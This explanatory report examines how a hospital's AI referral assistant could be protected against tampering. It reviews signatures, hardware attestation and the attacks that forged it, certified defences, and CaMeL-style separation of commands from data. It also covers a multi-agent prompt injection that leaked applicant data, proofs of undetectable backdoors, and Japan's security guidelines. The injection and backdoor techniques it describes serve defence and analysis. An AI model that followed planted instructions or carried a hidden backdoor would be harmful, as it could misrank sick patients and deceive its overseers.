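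## What can be guaranteed and what cannot

Access controls make the referral assistant harder to tamper with, but a dishonest engineer with a careless colleague can still get past them. A few things about the assistant are nearly certain if some assumptions hold. The table ranks five kinds of assurance from the firmest proof to the weakest.

| Assurance | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
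| Hash or signature on a file | The file is exactly the one that someone signed | The signing key is still secret |
| Mathematical certificate | One answer survives a limited amount of tampering | The attacker stays within the limit |
| Separating commands from data | Text that the system reads can't add to its actions | The separating code has no gaps |
| Attestation | A distant machine started the expected software | Nobody has extracted the machine's keys or interfered with its memory |
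| Testing | Failures are rare on inputs like those tested | Attackers send similar inputs |

A stronger guarantee isn't always more useful. Certificates offer the second-strongest guarantee, but at present they do almost nothing for the hospital. The hospital can't do without testing, even though its guarantee is the weakest.

### Hashes and signatures

The checksum on a model file is usually a SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 splits the file into 512-bit blocks and mixes them one after another into a running 256-bit value, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash.

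An attacker who wants a doctored model with the same hash as the original would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, or 10⁷⁷. A machine that tried a billion billion files a second would need about 10⁵¹ years. A dishonest publisher has an easier job, because they can vary both a clean file and a doctored one until the two hashes match. That takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or ten trillion years on the same machine. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but cryptographers have searched for more than twenty years without finding one.

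A publisher signs a model by combining the model's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that hash. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source software security, has a model-signing format that lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list.

Signing the whole list matters because a model usually comes with settings and a template, the text that the software wraps around each input, as well as its weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such templates, which gets past a signature that covers only the weights. Signing everything and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack completely, but publishers on open model sites rarely do this. In the hospital's case, someone could add a line favouring one clinic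 to the template without changing the signed weights.

Even a complete signature helps only if somebody checks it. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue, but customers still have to set up the check manually when they download and serve them, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). The developer's signature also stops applying once the provider rounds the weights to save money, because the rounded file has a different hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". The provider can close part of this gap by testing the rounded file and then signing it.

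Like a checksum, a signature can't show that the model was free of tampering when it was signed. But the hospital can use it to identify who is responsible if it wasn't, and to confirm that nobody without the key has changed the model since.

### Attestation

The hospital can't check the hash of a model that runs on the developer's servers, because it never sees the file. Attestation, in which hardware signs evidence about the software it is running, is meant to solve this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on servers with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs:

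1. The software runs in a protected area of memory, which the server's own operating system can't read or alter.
2. When the software starts, the hardware records a hash of it, called a measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to Intel, and the GPU adds a report that traces back to Nvidia.
4. The customer compares both with the expected values before trusting the machine.

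If the developer let the hospital check a measurement of the software that runs the model, the hospital could notice that someone had replaced the model overnight, provided that the measured software also checked the hash of the weights as it loaded them. The measurement describes the software at launch, so it would not reveal a hidden instruction in a letter that the model reads later.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with access to a server could forge this evidence using a device built for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The device sits between the processor and the memory and records the traffic. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data written to the same location always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers built a dictionary of encrypted values, matched it against the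 traffic while the processor was signing, and worked out the processor's secret attestation key. They then ran AI work without any protection and still passed Nvidia's check, using an attestation from a different computer. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack within weeks of two others, Battering RAM and WireTap.

The manufacturers didn't fix the problem. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), Chuang and colleagues report that AMD said it planned no countermeasure because its protection doesn't cover physical attacks, and that Intel indicated it couldn't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Some users began checking that a server is in a trusted data centre, which means they again have to trust the owner of the building, as attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

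Further attacks followed in 2026, and some needed no physical access:

- In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed "Fabricked", which let a malicious cloud company forge AMD's attestation reports using software alone. AMD issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older generation of AMD server processors.
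- In July, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker can divert an attested connection. The customer checks a genuine server and then sends the data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none of them prevented this, as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports.
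- In September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used $159 of parts to make a server's writes to memory disappear, so that the processor read old data as if it were new. On Intel machines, a backdoored program could then pass as a trusted one.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD replied that DDRop falls outside their threat models because the attacker needs brief physical access. That fairly describes what they promised, but customers often buy this protection because they don't want to trust the cloud company, whose technicians can open the server. For the hospital, attestation is good evidence that a remote intruder hasn't tampered with an updated machine, but weak evidence that whoever runs the data centre hasn't.

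### Mathematical certificates

A certificate is a proof that a particular answer would stay the same whatever an attacker did within a stated limit. One well-known method, randomised smoothing, suits images. Suppose the provider uses a small program to sort scanned pages into typed and handwritten. It adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. That answer is then certain to survive any change to the image smaller than

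R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer, and pB is the probability of the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from working out the worst an attacker can do. A change of size r shifts the cloud of noisy copies, which at worst lowers the leading answer's position on the bell curve by r/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. At r = 0.64 the shift is 1.28, both positions are zero and the two answers tie at 50 percent. Any smaller change leaves the leader ahead.

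A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values. If they run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a total change of 0.64, measured as Euclidean distance, can alter every value by about 0.012, or three of the 255 steps that image files normally use. Stronger noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it also makes the classifier less accurate.

Another kind of certificate protects against poisoned training data. The provider divides its old letters into 1,000 portions, trains a separate small model on each and lets the models vote on every new letter. Each old letter's content determines its portion, so adding one doesn't move the others. A poisoned letter can therefore change at most one model, and so at most one vote on each new letter.

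Suppose 620 models vote "urgent" and 380 vote "routine", and each poisoned letter can change at most one vote. After k poisoned letters, the worst result is 620 − k votes for "urgent" and 380 + k for "routine". "Urgent" still wins with up to 119 poisoned letters, but 120 could produce a tie.

Neither method can do much for large language models today. Voting requires many models, each trained on a small part of the data. If a developer split the 260 billion tokens in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues into 1,000 portions, each model would learn from 260 million, about 2 percent of what the smallest model in that experiment received. Such models would write poorly. To guarantee that the vote survives 250 poisoned documents, the developer would also need at least 751 of the 1,000 models to agree.

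Randomised smoothing has a different problem with text, because small changes that would leave an image's meaning intact can reverse the meaning of a sentence, such as adding "no" before "chest pain". Methods for text can instead guarantee protection against changes to a limited number of words. This guarantee is of little use to the hospital, because the clinic writes the whole letter.

Voting could still help the provider with its own fine-tuning. The provider could divide the old letters among the models by clinic instead of by letter, so that each clinic can affect only one model however many letters it sends. With 50 models and a vote of 40 to 10, 14 dishonest clinics could not change the answer. This guarantee wouldn't cover the bought model that the provider fine-tunes. If all 50 models started from the same backdoored file, they would probably all vote the same way.

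### Separating commands from data

A language model reads instructions and data as one run of text, which is why a line in a letter can redirect it. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2025 with CaMeL, a design for agents that use tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL by adding checks on a plan before it runs, explains the original:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program with the steps to take.
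2. An interpreter, the software that runs this program, calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a quarantined model reads the document and returns a value. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and checks the labels against the operator's policies before each tool call.

A hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model. It can change a value, but it can't add a step to the program.

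At the hospital, this would stop the clinic that tries to delete chest pain from the referral criteria, even if the assistant had permission to edit them, because the program has no step for editing. It wouldn't stop the clinic with the knee patient, because the quarantined model would read the hidden line and return "urgent", and the program would write that rank.

The provider could narrow this gap by asking the quarantined model for facts instead of a rank. The model would report whether the letter mentions chest pain and copy the words that mention it. A simple program would check that those words appear in the visible text and then calculate the rank from the hospital's rules. A clinic could still lie about the patient, but only in text that a person could see.

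Several teams have measured how secure these designs are and how much they reduce the number of tasks completed. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested 15 openly available models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer. Their design, CapLite, commits to its actions before it reads any outside text. It also rejects any recipient, amount or destination that the user's request doesn't state. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, compared CaMeL with their agent, Randori, on banking tasks. The figures given here from their tests are for GPT-5.2.

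| Tested by | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | None | 16.7% | 59.4% |
| | CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% |
| | CapLite | 0% | 28.1% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL, policies off | 0.4% | 66.7% |
| | CaMeL, policies on | 0% | 37.5% |
| | Randori | 0.5% | 75% |

The security figures are excellent, but the defences make ordinary tasks much harder, at least for small models. CaMeL requires the model to write a working program, and one small model failed to write one in 68 percent of the tests. CapLite doesn't need a program, but in 43 percent of its failures on ordinary tasks, the small model's plan left out a necessary action. The banking test had only 16 tasks, which Garby and colleagues ran three times each, so the gap between 67 and 75 percent could easily be chance.

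Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks with five models. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' main finding is that CaMeL's protection can fail in systems with several agents. They gave three agents this protection and asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie. The first agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The second put the summary into a message to the third, which was supposed to send it. The third treated the message as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker's address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the planted text had turned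 from data into a command along the way. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent and an untrusted source has this weakness.

Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and never with the two channels. The hospital would need something like this if the assistant passed letters on to a separate booking agent.

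CaMeL's tracking of secrets also has gaps. Garby and colleagues point out that the interpreter marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it, so a program can leak the secret by leaving a variable unchanged. They wrote their own interpreter so that a computer could check its security proof, which rules out this class of mistake. Their theorem still allows a plan to declare untrusted data trustworthy where the task requires it. The two attacks that succeeded against Randori used this exception. The user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file.

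However, *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a "CaMeL-style" defence hardly changed the success of attacks on five models. The tested version fixed the policy in advance, as CaMeL does, but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model, so the result is weak evidence about the complete design. It still matters to buyers, because a provider could in good faith call a similar partial version "CaMeL".

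### What testing can show

If the hospital tests the assistant on 10,000 letters and finds no failures, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. With a failure rate of p, the chance of 10,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when p ≈ 0.0003. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same upper bound.

At 1,000 letters a day, a rate of 0.03 percent would still mean about 110 failures a year. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the hospital would need three million tests without a failure.

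The calculation assumes that the test letters and future letters are drawn at random from the same pile. An attacker chooses which letters to send, so the limit doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary letters.

Perfect scores in attack tests can support different conclusions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their multi-agent tests without any added protection. They warn against treating this as immunity, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large test. CapLite resisted all 13,935 attacks in its main test, and that score supports an argument about its code. The software can't add an action after reading the attacker's text, whatever that text is, so the tests mainly check that Xu and colleagues built it correctly. The argument doesn't cover the wording of messages, dates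 or the agent's final answer, and the count leaves out 300 attacks, 20 for each model, that targeted the final answer.

### Undetectable backdoors

Better tests can't solve this problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key and delivers a program that works well. With the key, the company can slightly change any application to get the answer it wants from the program. The backdoor is undetectable if no practical method can distinguish the program from an honestly trained one.

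They proved two main results, which differ in what the bank can see.

If the bank can only try inputs, the company can put an undetectable backdoor in any model. It adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If the signature is valid, the program gives the company's answer, and otherwise it gives the normal one. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the original and backdoored programs differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Someone who could read the program's inner workings might notice the check.

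Even if the bank can see everything, including the weights and the training data, the company can hide a backdoor in two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The company trains on the agreed data by the agreed method and tampers only with the initial random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, a standard assumption in cryptography.

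Both prove that some backdoors are undetectable, but scanners and paired tests can still catch poorly hidden ones and remain worth using. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key could fool the model more effectively than the company that held it.

Later work has brought the theorem closer to real systems:

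- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger result to language models. It relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use, and the honest models would have to contain scrambled parts as well.
- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in ordinary image classifiers. On one standard set of images the trigger worked more than 93 percent of the time, and three detectors did little better than guessing. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points.
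- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 method to two modern kinds of image classifier, and reports no theoretical obstacle to other kinds.
- Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some backdoors in deep networks would escape almost any test, even with unlimited computing power. The network has to begin with a fixed layer of random numbers, and the key makes different inputs look alike to the model rather than producing any chosen answer.

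None of these is a practical recipe for the hospital's language model, but the direction is clear. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues also doesn't cover an auditor who has the original file, because it compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added. Such an auditor would see immediately that someone had changed the model, so the attack works best on buyers who have no original to compare it with.

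Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend looking for ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. A developer could prove that it followed an agreed training method with random numbers supplied by the customer. That works if the customer is paying only for computing power, but the hospital is also paying for the developer's expertise and has no method of its own to prescribe. More training doesn't reliably help, because signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding noise to the input works only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) presents a way to remove backdoors without detecting them, but only where the right answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, which urgency ranks probably don't.

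As a less rigorous defence, the hospital could have a different developer's model turn each letter into a short list of facts before the assistant ranks it. A hidden signature depends on exact details of the input, so this would probably destroy one hidden in spacing or spelling. It would not stop a backdoor that responds to an ordinary diagnosis.

### What "ensure" can mean

The Japanese duty is for businesses to "ensure" security so that unauthorised manipulation doesn't change or stop their AI. There are good arguments for two different readings of "ensure".

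On the strict reading, a business has failed if the manipulation succeeds, however careful it was. This is what "ensure" normally means, since someone who promises to ensure that a door is locked has broken the promise if it turns out to be unlocked. The strict reading also rightly puts the risk on the hospital and its suppliers, who decided to use the assistant and how much power to give it, rather than on patients, who didn't choose it. The theorems about backdoors are a weaker excuse than they seem, because a business that can't make its model trustworthy can give it less to do.

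The hospital could, for example, have a person check every letter for danger signs within a day, whatever its rank. No backdoor or hidden line could then delay an urgent patient by more than a day. At the earlier estimate of 30 seconds a letter, this would take four people a little over two hours each day. The hospital has to decide whether the guarantee is worth that staff time.

On the weaker reading, a business has done its duty if it took reasonable measures. One argument for this reading is that nobody can meet the strict one. A buyer can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor, a cloud customer can't see who opens the server, and a false letter may be indistinguishable from a true one. AMD warns in its bulletin that computer systems have vulnerabilities "that cannot be completely prevented or mitigated", and the Japanese ministries themselves concede that vulnerabilities never disappear.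 Banerjee and Aarne accept that certainty about a model's integrity may never come, and recommend several layers of defence for that reason. The strict reading would also give nobody a reason to improve, because a careful hospital would be as much at fault as a careless one.

The weaker reading is right about the AI's behaviour as a whole. Behaviour includes the response to every possible input, and no existing method can vouch for that in a large language model. But "ensure" can mean more than reasonable measures for particular properties that the parties name in advance and that something outside the model enforces. The hospital's contract could require the provider to guarantee that:

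- only model files with the agreed hashes run
- no text in a letter can change the criteria or another patient's record
- no letter waits more than a day for a human reader
- any clinician on duty can stop the assistant.

If one of these guarantees fails, the provider or the hospital has broken a promise it could have kept, whatever its intentions. The guarantees still depend on the locks, keys and code behind them, but people can inspect those far more easily than billions of weights. The accuracy of each rank would still be judged by whether reasonable measures were taken.

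A provider could abuse this division by guaranteeing only what is easy, so the hospital should write the list. What counts as reasonable changes as better methods become available. In 2024 a provider could fairly say that a filter was the best available protection against hidden instructions. That claim is harder to defend in 2026 for an agent that can send email and edit records, because there are now designs that keep outside text from adding to an agent's actions. These designs reduce the performance of the strongest models much less than that of small ones.

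## The duty in Japan's guidelines

Japan's ministries set a general duty, suggest measures for meeting it and let each business choose among them. They don't require guarantees as specific as those the hospital could write into its contract.

### From 2017 to version 1.2

The duty first applied to developers. In 2017 the Conference toward AI Network Society, the panel that listed shutdown among its countermeasures, asked them to check that a system operates as intended and is "not steered by unauthorized third parties". That wording fits an outsider who takes control of a system better than one who only stops it.

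MIC followed in 2019 with the *AI Utilization Guidelines*, which extended the principles to people who provide or use AI. METI had its own guidelines on how companies should organise themselves to put AI principles into practice. In April 2024 MIC and METI merged the three sets into version 1.0 of the *AI Guidelines for Business*, so developers, providers and business users now share one duty.

The ministries chose guidance over binding rules because Japan needs AI to make up for a shrinking workforce, legislation lags behind the technology, and detailed rules might hold back innovation. They call the guidelines a living document and have revised them each spring since.

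Version 1.2 adds definitions of newer kinds of system, including AI agents. MIC and METI define an AI agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to reach a particular goal, and they include systems with only some autonomy. The duty covers agents because they are defined as AI systems.

### What version 1.2 asks for under security

Under the duty itself, MIC and METI list four things for every business to do:

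- take reasonable measures, by the technical standard of the time, to keep the system confidential, intact and available
- understand the system's characteristics and check that the connections it needs for normal operation are properly set up
- recognise that nobody can completely eliminate vulnerabilities
- keep up with new ways of attacking AI from outside.

What counts as "reasonable" depends on the business as well as the date. The ministries want businesses to match their effort to the severity and likelihood of the harm a system could do, and they accept that businesses have limited resources. A small hospital could therefore argue for cheaper measures than a bank's, but not for weak ones, because a wrong ranking can endanger a life.

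To check the connections, the hospital would confirm that the assistant looks up the right records and writes to the right queue. It should also look for connections the assistant doesn't need, such as one that lets it edit the referral criteria. The ministries don't mention unneeded connections at this point in the guidelines, although they do want businesses to explain the risks of linking an AI system to others over the internet.

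The ministries attribute the remaining vulnerabilities to tiny alterations in a model's input data. In an example from the annex to MIC's technical guidelines, someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a sign closing a road to vehicles, and an image-recognition system reads it as a 100 km/h speed limit. One defence is to reduce the number of colours in the picture, which can smooth away the noise, and compare the system's outputs before and after. A large difference suggests tampering.

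The hospital should take this seriously if its assistant reads scanned letters as images, because attacks on image recognition sometimes also work on language models that process images. MIC warns that the defences used for image recognition may not transfer as easily.

The advice about new attacks mentions only external ones. The duty is broader, because an employee can also manipulate a system without authorisation, as someone at xAI did with Grok's system prompt.

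### Separate duties for developers, providers and business users

MIC and METI add duties for each role to the shared ones.

| | Developer | Provider | Business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Build security in throughout development, and identify what to watch for at each step as new attacks appear | Put security measures in place and deal with vulnerabilities | Carry out security measures |
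| Information | Report risks, failures, and updates with the reasons for them | Document the system's architecture and inform the people involved | Inform the people involved |
| Records and agreements | Keep work records so that others can check them later | Document the terms of service | Use the documents supplied and keep to the agreements |

The developer's duty to report updates is useful for security, although the ministries list it under transparency. If the developer tells the provider about each update and the provider tells the hospital, staff who notice a sudden change in the rankings can check whether a scheduled update explains it. If no update does, they have reason to look for an intruder.

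The hospital's security duty is the vaguest. Business users should use the system as the provider intended and tell the provider when circumstances change. That suits a customer who only reads the results, but this hospital also controls the referral criteria and the assistant's access to records, so it needs some of the provider's measures too. The guidelines' main text covers what businesses should do, and a separate appendix covers how, with goals and hypothetical examples for each role.

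MIC and METI encourage developers of the most advanced systems to consult a more specific code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Japan-led Hiroshima AI Process. The code includes keeping model weights in a secure environment with limited access and running a programme to detect insider threats. These measures would help against a dishonest engineer, a risk that the general security advice barely covers.

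### MIC's technical guidelines

MIC wrote its technical guidelines of March 2026 for developers and providers. They are not intended for the hospital unless it also builds or runs its own service.

MIC defines security as a state in which improper operation does not leak confidential information or cause the AI system to change or stop in unintended ways. The wording closely follows an evaluation guide by Japan AISI, which uses "LLM system" (a system built on a large language model) instead of "AI system". Japan AISI presents this state as a goal, and MIC likewise warns that its measures can't remove every threat. MIC expects businesses to combine several measures and test them by attacking their own systems.

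The ministry sorts threats by what an attacker needs. Its two main threats, prompt injection and denial of service, require only text. The other three need preparation or persistence:

- **Data poisoning** requires a way to get material into the training data.
- **Doctored models** work only if a provider installs one.
- **Model extraction** means copying a model by questioning it many times and analysing the probability it gives to each word.

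This is a sensible way to judge how easy an attack is, but MIC leaves out the hospital's first-ranked threat, someone using a stolen login to change the prompt or the criteria. MIC covers this ordinary security problem only through basic measures such as audit logs and suitable permissions for developers.

The ministry matches six measures to the main attacks.

| Measure | Taken by | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Denial of service |
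|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist improper instructions | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security instructions in the system prompt | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking the user's input | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking outside data | Provider | | Yes | |
| Checking the output | Provider | Yes | Yes | |
| Limiting permissions | Provider | Yes | Yes | |

In this table, MIC leaves the box for output checks against denial of service empty. Yet the MIC annex recommends limiting the length of replies for that purpose, under the heading of output checks. A provider who worked only from the table would miss this token cap, one of the most dependable defences against overload.

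MIC gives shorter advice on the other three threats. Developers and providers can check where training data came from, and providers can check whether a model is trustworthy before installing it. Against extraction, a provider can limit the rate of requests and stop the system from revealing word probabilities. If the system has to reveal them, the provider can round them or add random noise.

Most of the annex consists of practical examples. A provider might tell a model that writes database queries to use only certain tables, never to change data, and to answer with a fixed refusal if a user asks for more. MIC also suggests labelling stored documents by department or rank, so that the software fetches only those the user is allowed to see.

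### The two worked chatbots

MIC applies its table to two invented chatbots. Both use a model bought from another company.

| | Internal chatbot | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Staff of one organisation | Anyone outside it |
| Source of extra information | The organisation's own document store | Public information on the internet |
| Main attacks | A user extracts documents they shouldn't see, or a planted file changes the answers | A user extracts the system prompt or overloads the service, or a web page hides instructions |
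| Main measures | All six | All except limiting permissions |

MIC probably leaves out permission limits for the public chatbot because the chatbot fetches only information that anyone can read. That makes sense as long as the chatbot can't do anything else. If the company later lets it book appointments, the provider needs to limit its permissions too.

The referral assistant has features of both examples. Like the internal chatbot, it serves only staff and has access to private records, but strangers write most of what it reads. Its provider should therefore protect the records as in the first example and plan for hostile text and overload as in the second. MIC offers the examples to help readers think through their own systems, so combining them fits its advice.

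### Why MIC leaves out AI agents

MIC excludes agents because the technology is changing too fast to settle which threats and defences are specific to them. Several companies objected when the ministry consulted on a draft between 26 December 2025 and 29 January 2026.

Cisco called the exclusion of agents contradictory, since MIC's introduction names them among the sources of new threats. It also argued that MIC's diagram already fits an agent, because the orchestrator calls outside systems and an agent only needs their results to return to the orchestrator so that it can act again. Fujitsu made a similar point about the orchestrator and asked for at least minimal notes on agents. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said businesses were already using agents and the risk had shifted from bad inputs and outputs to bad behaviour.

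MIC replied that an orchestrator follows a plan that people have defined in advance, whereas an agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. By that distinction, the guidelines cover the referral assistant while it follows its fixed sequence, but not the upgraded version, which would choose when to message clinics or book appointments.

The distinction is clear enough, but it leaves providers without technical advice from MIC for agents, the systems that can do the most damage. Some defences change slowly even if the threats change quickly. Security agencies in five other countries gave advice on agents in 2026, much of it about separate identities, short-lived credentials and human approval. MIC's own advice on permissions and on checking tool calls also applies to agents. The general duty still applies to providers that build agents, despite the exclusion.

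MIC has promised to add to the guidelines when necessary. As of late 2026, waiting for the technology to settle looks like a poor plan because agents already carry out long tasks unaided.

### What the consultation changed

MIC received 52 submissions, 14 from companies and other organisations and 38 from individuals. It accepted many small corrections. After comments from the consultancy PwC, it added a footnote about human error and a warning about storing passwords in a program's settings. Comments from Fujitsu and Salesforce led to a footnote about planted reference documents. MIC rejected most requests to widen the guidelines or make them firmer.

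**Control over prompt changes.** PwC wanted providers to treat the system prompt and filter settings as security settings, with version records, review, approval and a way to return to an earlier version. MIC answered by restating that the guidelines aim to prevent leaks and unintended changes or stops. That is a weak answer, because an unreviewed edit to a prompt can cause an unintended change. The person who changed Grok's prompt bypassed a procedure similar to the one PwC described.

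MIC wrote in the draft that checking the reliability of training data "may be important" in some cases. The online retailer Rakuten and the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, asked it to call such checks indispensable, giving the example of models used to run mobile networks. MIC kept its wording because the need for checks depends on what a system is for.

The companies have a good case for important systems, since a few hundred poisoned documents can affect even a large model. But a provider that buys a finished model usually can't inspect the model's training data. A rule requiring businesses to check the data they add themselves would be easier to follow, and would cover the old referral letters that the hospital's provider used for tuning.

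More than a dozen comments from individuals were about tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, which add noise to a picture to stop AI models from learning from it properly. Artists feared that they would count as attackers under MIC's description of data poisoning. They argued that their pictures harm only developers who take them without asking. One commenter said that some websites hide prompt injections in their pages because crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, ignore requests to stay away.

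MIC replied that it describes attacks in general and doesn't decide whether a particular act is one, and that the guidelines create no penalties. This leaves open which acts count as attacks, a question that a definition based on permission can partly answer. An artist who alters a picture and posts it for people to look at is changing their own work and hasn't asked any developer to train on it. The clinic with the hidden line, however, sends its letter to the hospital knowing that the assistant will act on it.

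The distinction becomes harder to draw if the artist chooses noise in order to spoil a particular company's model. The developer chose to collect the picture but didn't agree to that effect. In both cases, the developer's practical remedy is to get data from people who have agreed to supply it, as several commenters suggested.

**Small providers.** The Japanese company Hirota Kaihatsu argued that a business that only passes users' messages to someone else's model can't reliably detect bad intentions. It gave the example of a user who asks about neglected security holes, learns that many webcams still use their factory passwords, and tells the AI to do "that". The same instruction would be harmless after a conversation about noughts and crosses. A filter that read each message separately would miss the difference, though one that read the whole conversation might catch it.

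Amazon Web Services wanted MIC to set out how developers, providers and users share responsibility. MIC told both companies that the guidelines don't determine who is responsible for a threat. Under the business guidelines, the parties should settle responsibility in their contracts.

The Japan Association of New Economy described a trial in which a harassment-detection tool flagged every legitimate exchange about the business's own content. The association wanted businesses to be able to adjust filters for each use. The hospital has the same problem if a filter holds back honest letters.

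### Japan AISI's guides to testing

MIC refers developers and providers to Japan AISI for help checking whether their measures work. Japan AISI's evaluation guide covers language models and systems that also handle images. It treats security as one of several aspects to evaluate, and includes configuration mistakes as well as malicious attacks. A separate guide covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

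The provider could use the evaluation guide to decide which properties of the referral assistant to check, such as whether a letter can change another patient's rank. It could then use the red-teaming guide to plan attacks and see whether the filters and permissions stop them.

Japan AISI also publishes an evaluation tool with security test data, which MIC recommends along with a dataset from the National Institute of Informatics. Cisco objected to naming particular tools because they go out of date, and proposed listing what any good tool should do, including trying unfamiliar injection techniques and updating its tests continually. MIC kept the names, explaining that these were major tools from Japanese public bodies.

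Cisco's concern is reasonable, because a model can do well on a published test and still fail against someone who writes new attacks. Cisco also argued that providers have to test their own finished service, since the developer can't foresee the weaknesses that a particular document store or connection introduces. MIC responded by adding that red teaming is important for confirming that defences work.

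### The legal weight of the duty

MIC and METI describe the guidelines as non-binding, so a business does not break the law merely by ignoring them. The ministries warn, however, that a business may lose commercial opportunities if society considers its efforts inadequate.

The AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, tells businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalty for those that don't. In December, the government's AI Strategic Headquarters issued a guideline under Article 13 of the Act, and this guideline also encourages voluntary efforts.

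Other laws do bind the hospital and its suppliers. The referral letters contain health information, so Japan's law on personal information applies to them. Under the Civil Code, people must also pay for harm they cause through negligence. If a patient died after a hidden instruction moved another clinic's patients up the queue, the family could sue the hospital or the provider for negligence.

In such a case, the guidelines would probably matter as evidence. The family's lawyer could point out that MIC had publicly recommended checking outside data and limiting permissions, and ask why the provider had done neither. The provider could answer that the guidelines are voluntary and that another measure gave the same protection. Even if the provider had followed all of MIC's advice, a court would still ask whether that was enough for a system that ranks sick people.

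The ministries give some practical advice on liability but do not rule on it. They advise businesses to consider possible damages claims when deciding how long to keep logs, and to make clear in contracts who is responsible for what. Such a contract can turn voluntary advice into an obligation. If the hospital's contract requires the provider to check every letter for hidden instructions, failing to do so is a breach even though MIC only recommended the check.

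MIC does claim one specific legal benefit, concerning trade secrets. Japanese law protects a business's secrets only if they are useful, not publicly known, and kept under proper control. MIC thinks that a business can meet the last condition if it manages its secret data properly and uses an AI system with the recommended protections, even if the data later leaks from the system. When Toshiba asked whether the measures had become compulsory for this purpose, MIC said that they had not, and that taking them is only one factor in showing proper control.

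The Nippon Association of Consumer Specialists, a consumer group, wanted the guidelines to go further. It asked for a minimum set of measures that every developer and provider would have to take, and stricter ones for government, medical and financial services. It argued that consumers can't protect themselves from a careless provider because they can't see how an AI system works. Amazon Web Services, by contrast, warned that rules demanding complete security would be impossible to obey, and wanted businesses to choose their own methods.

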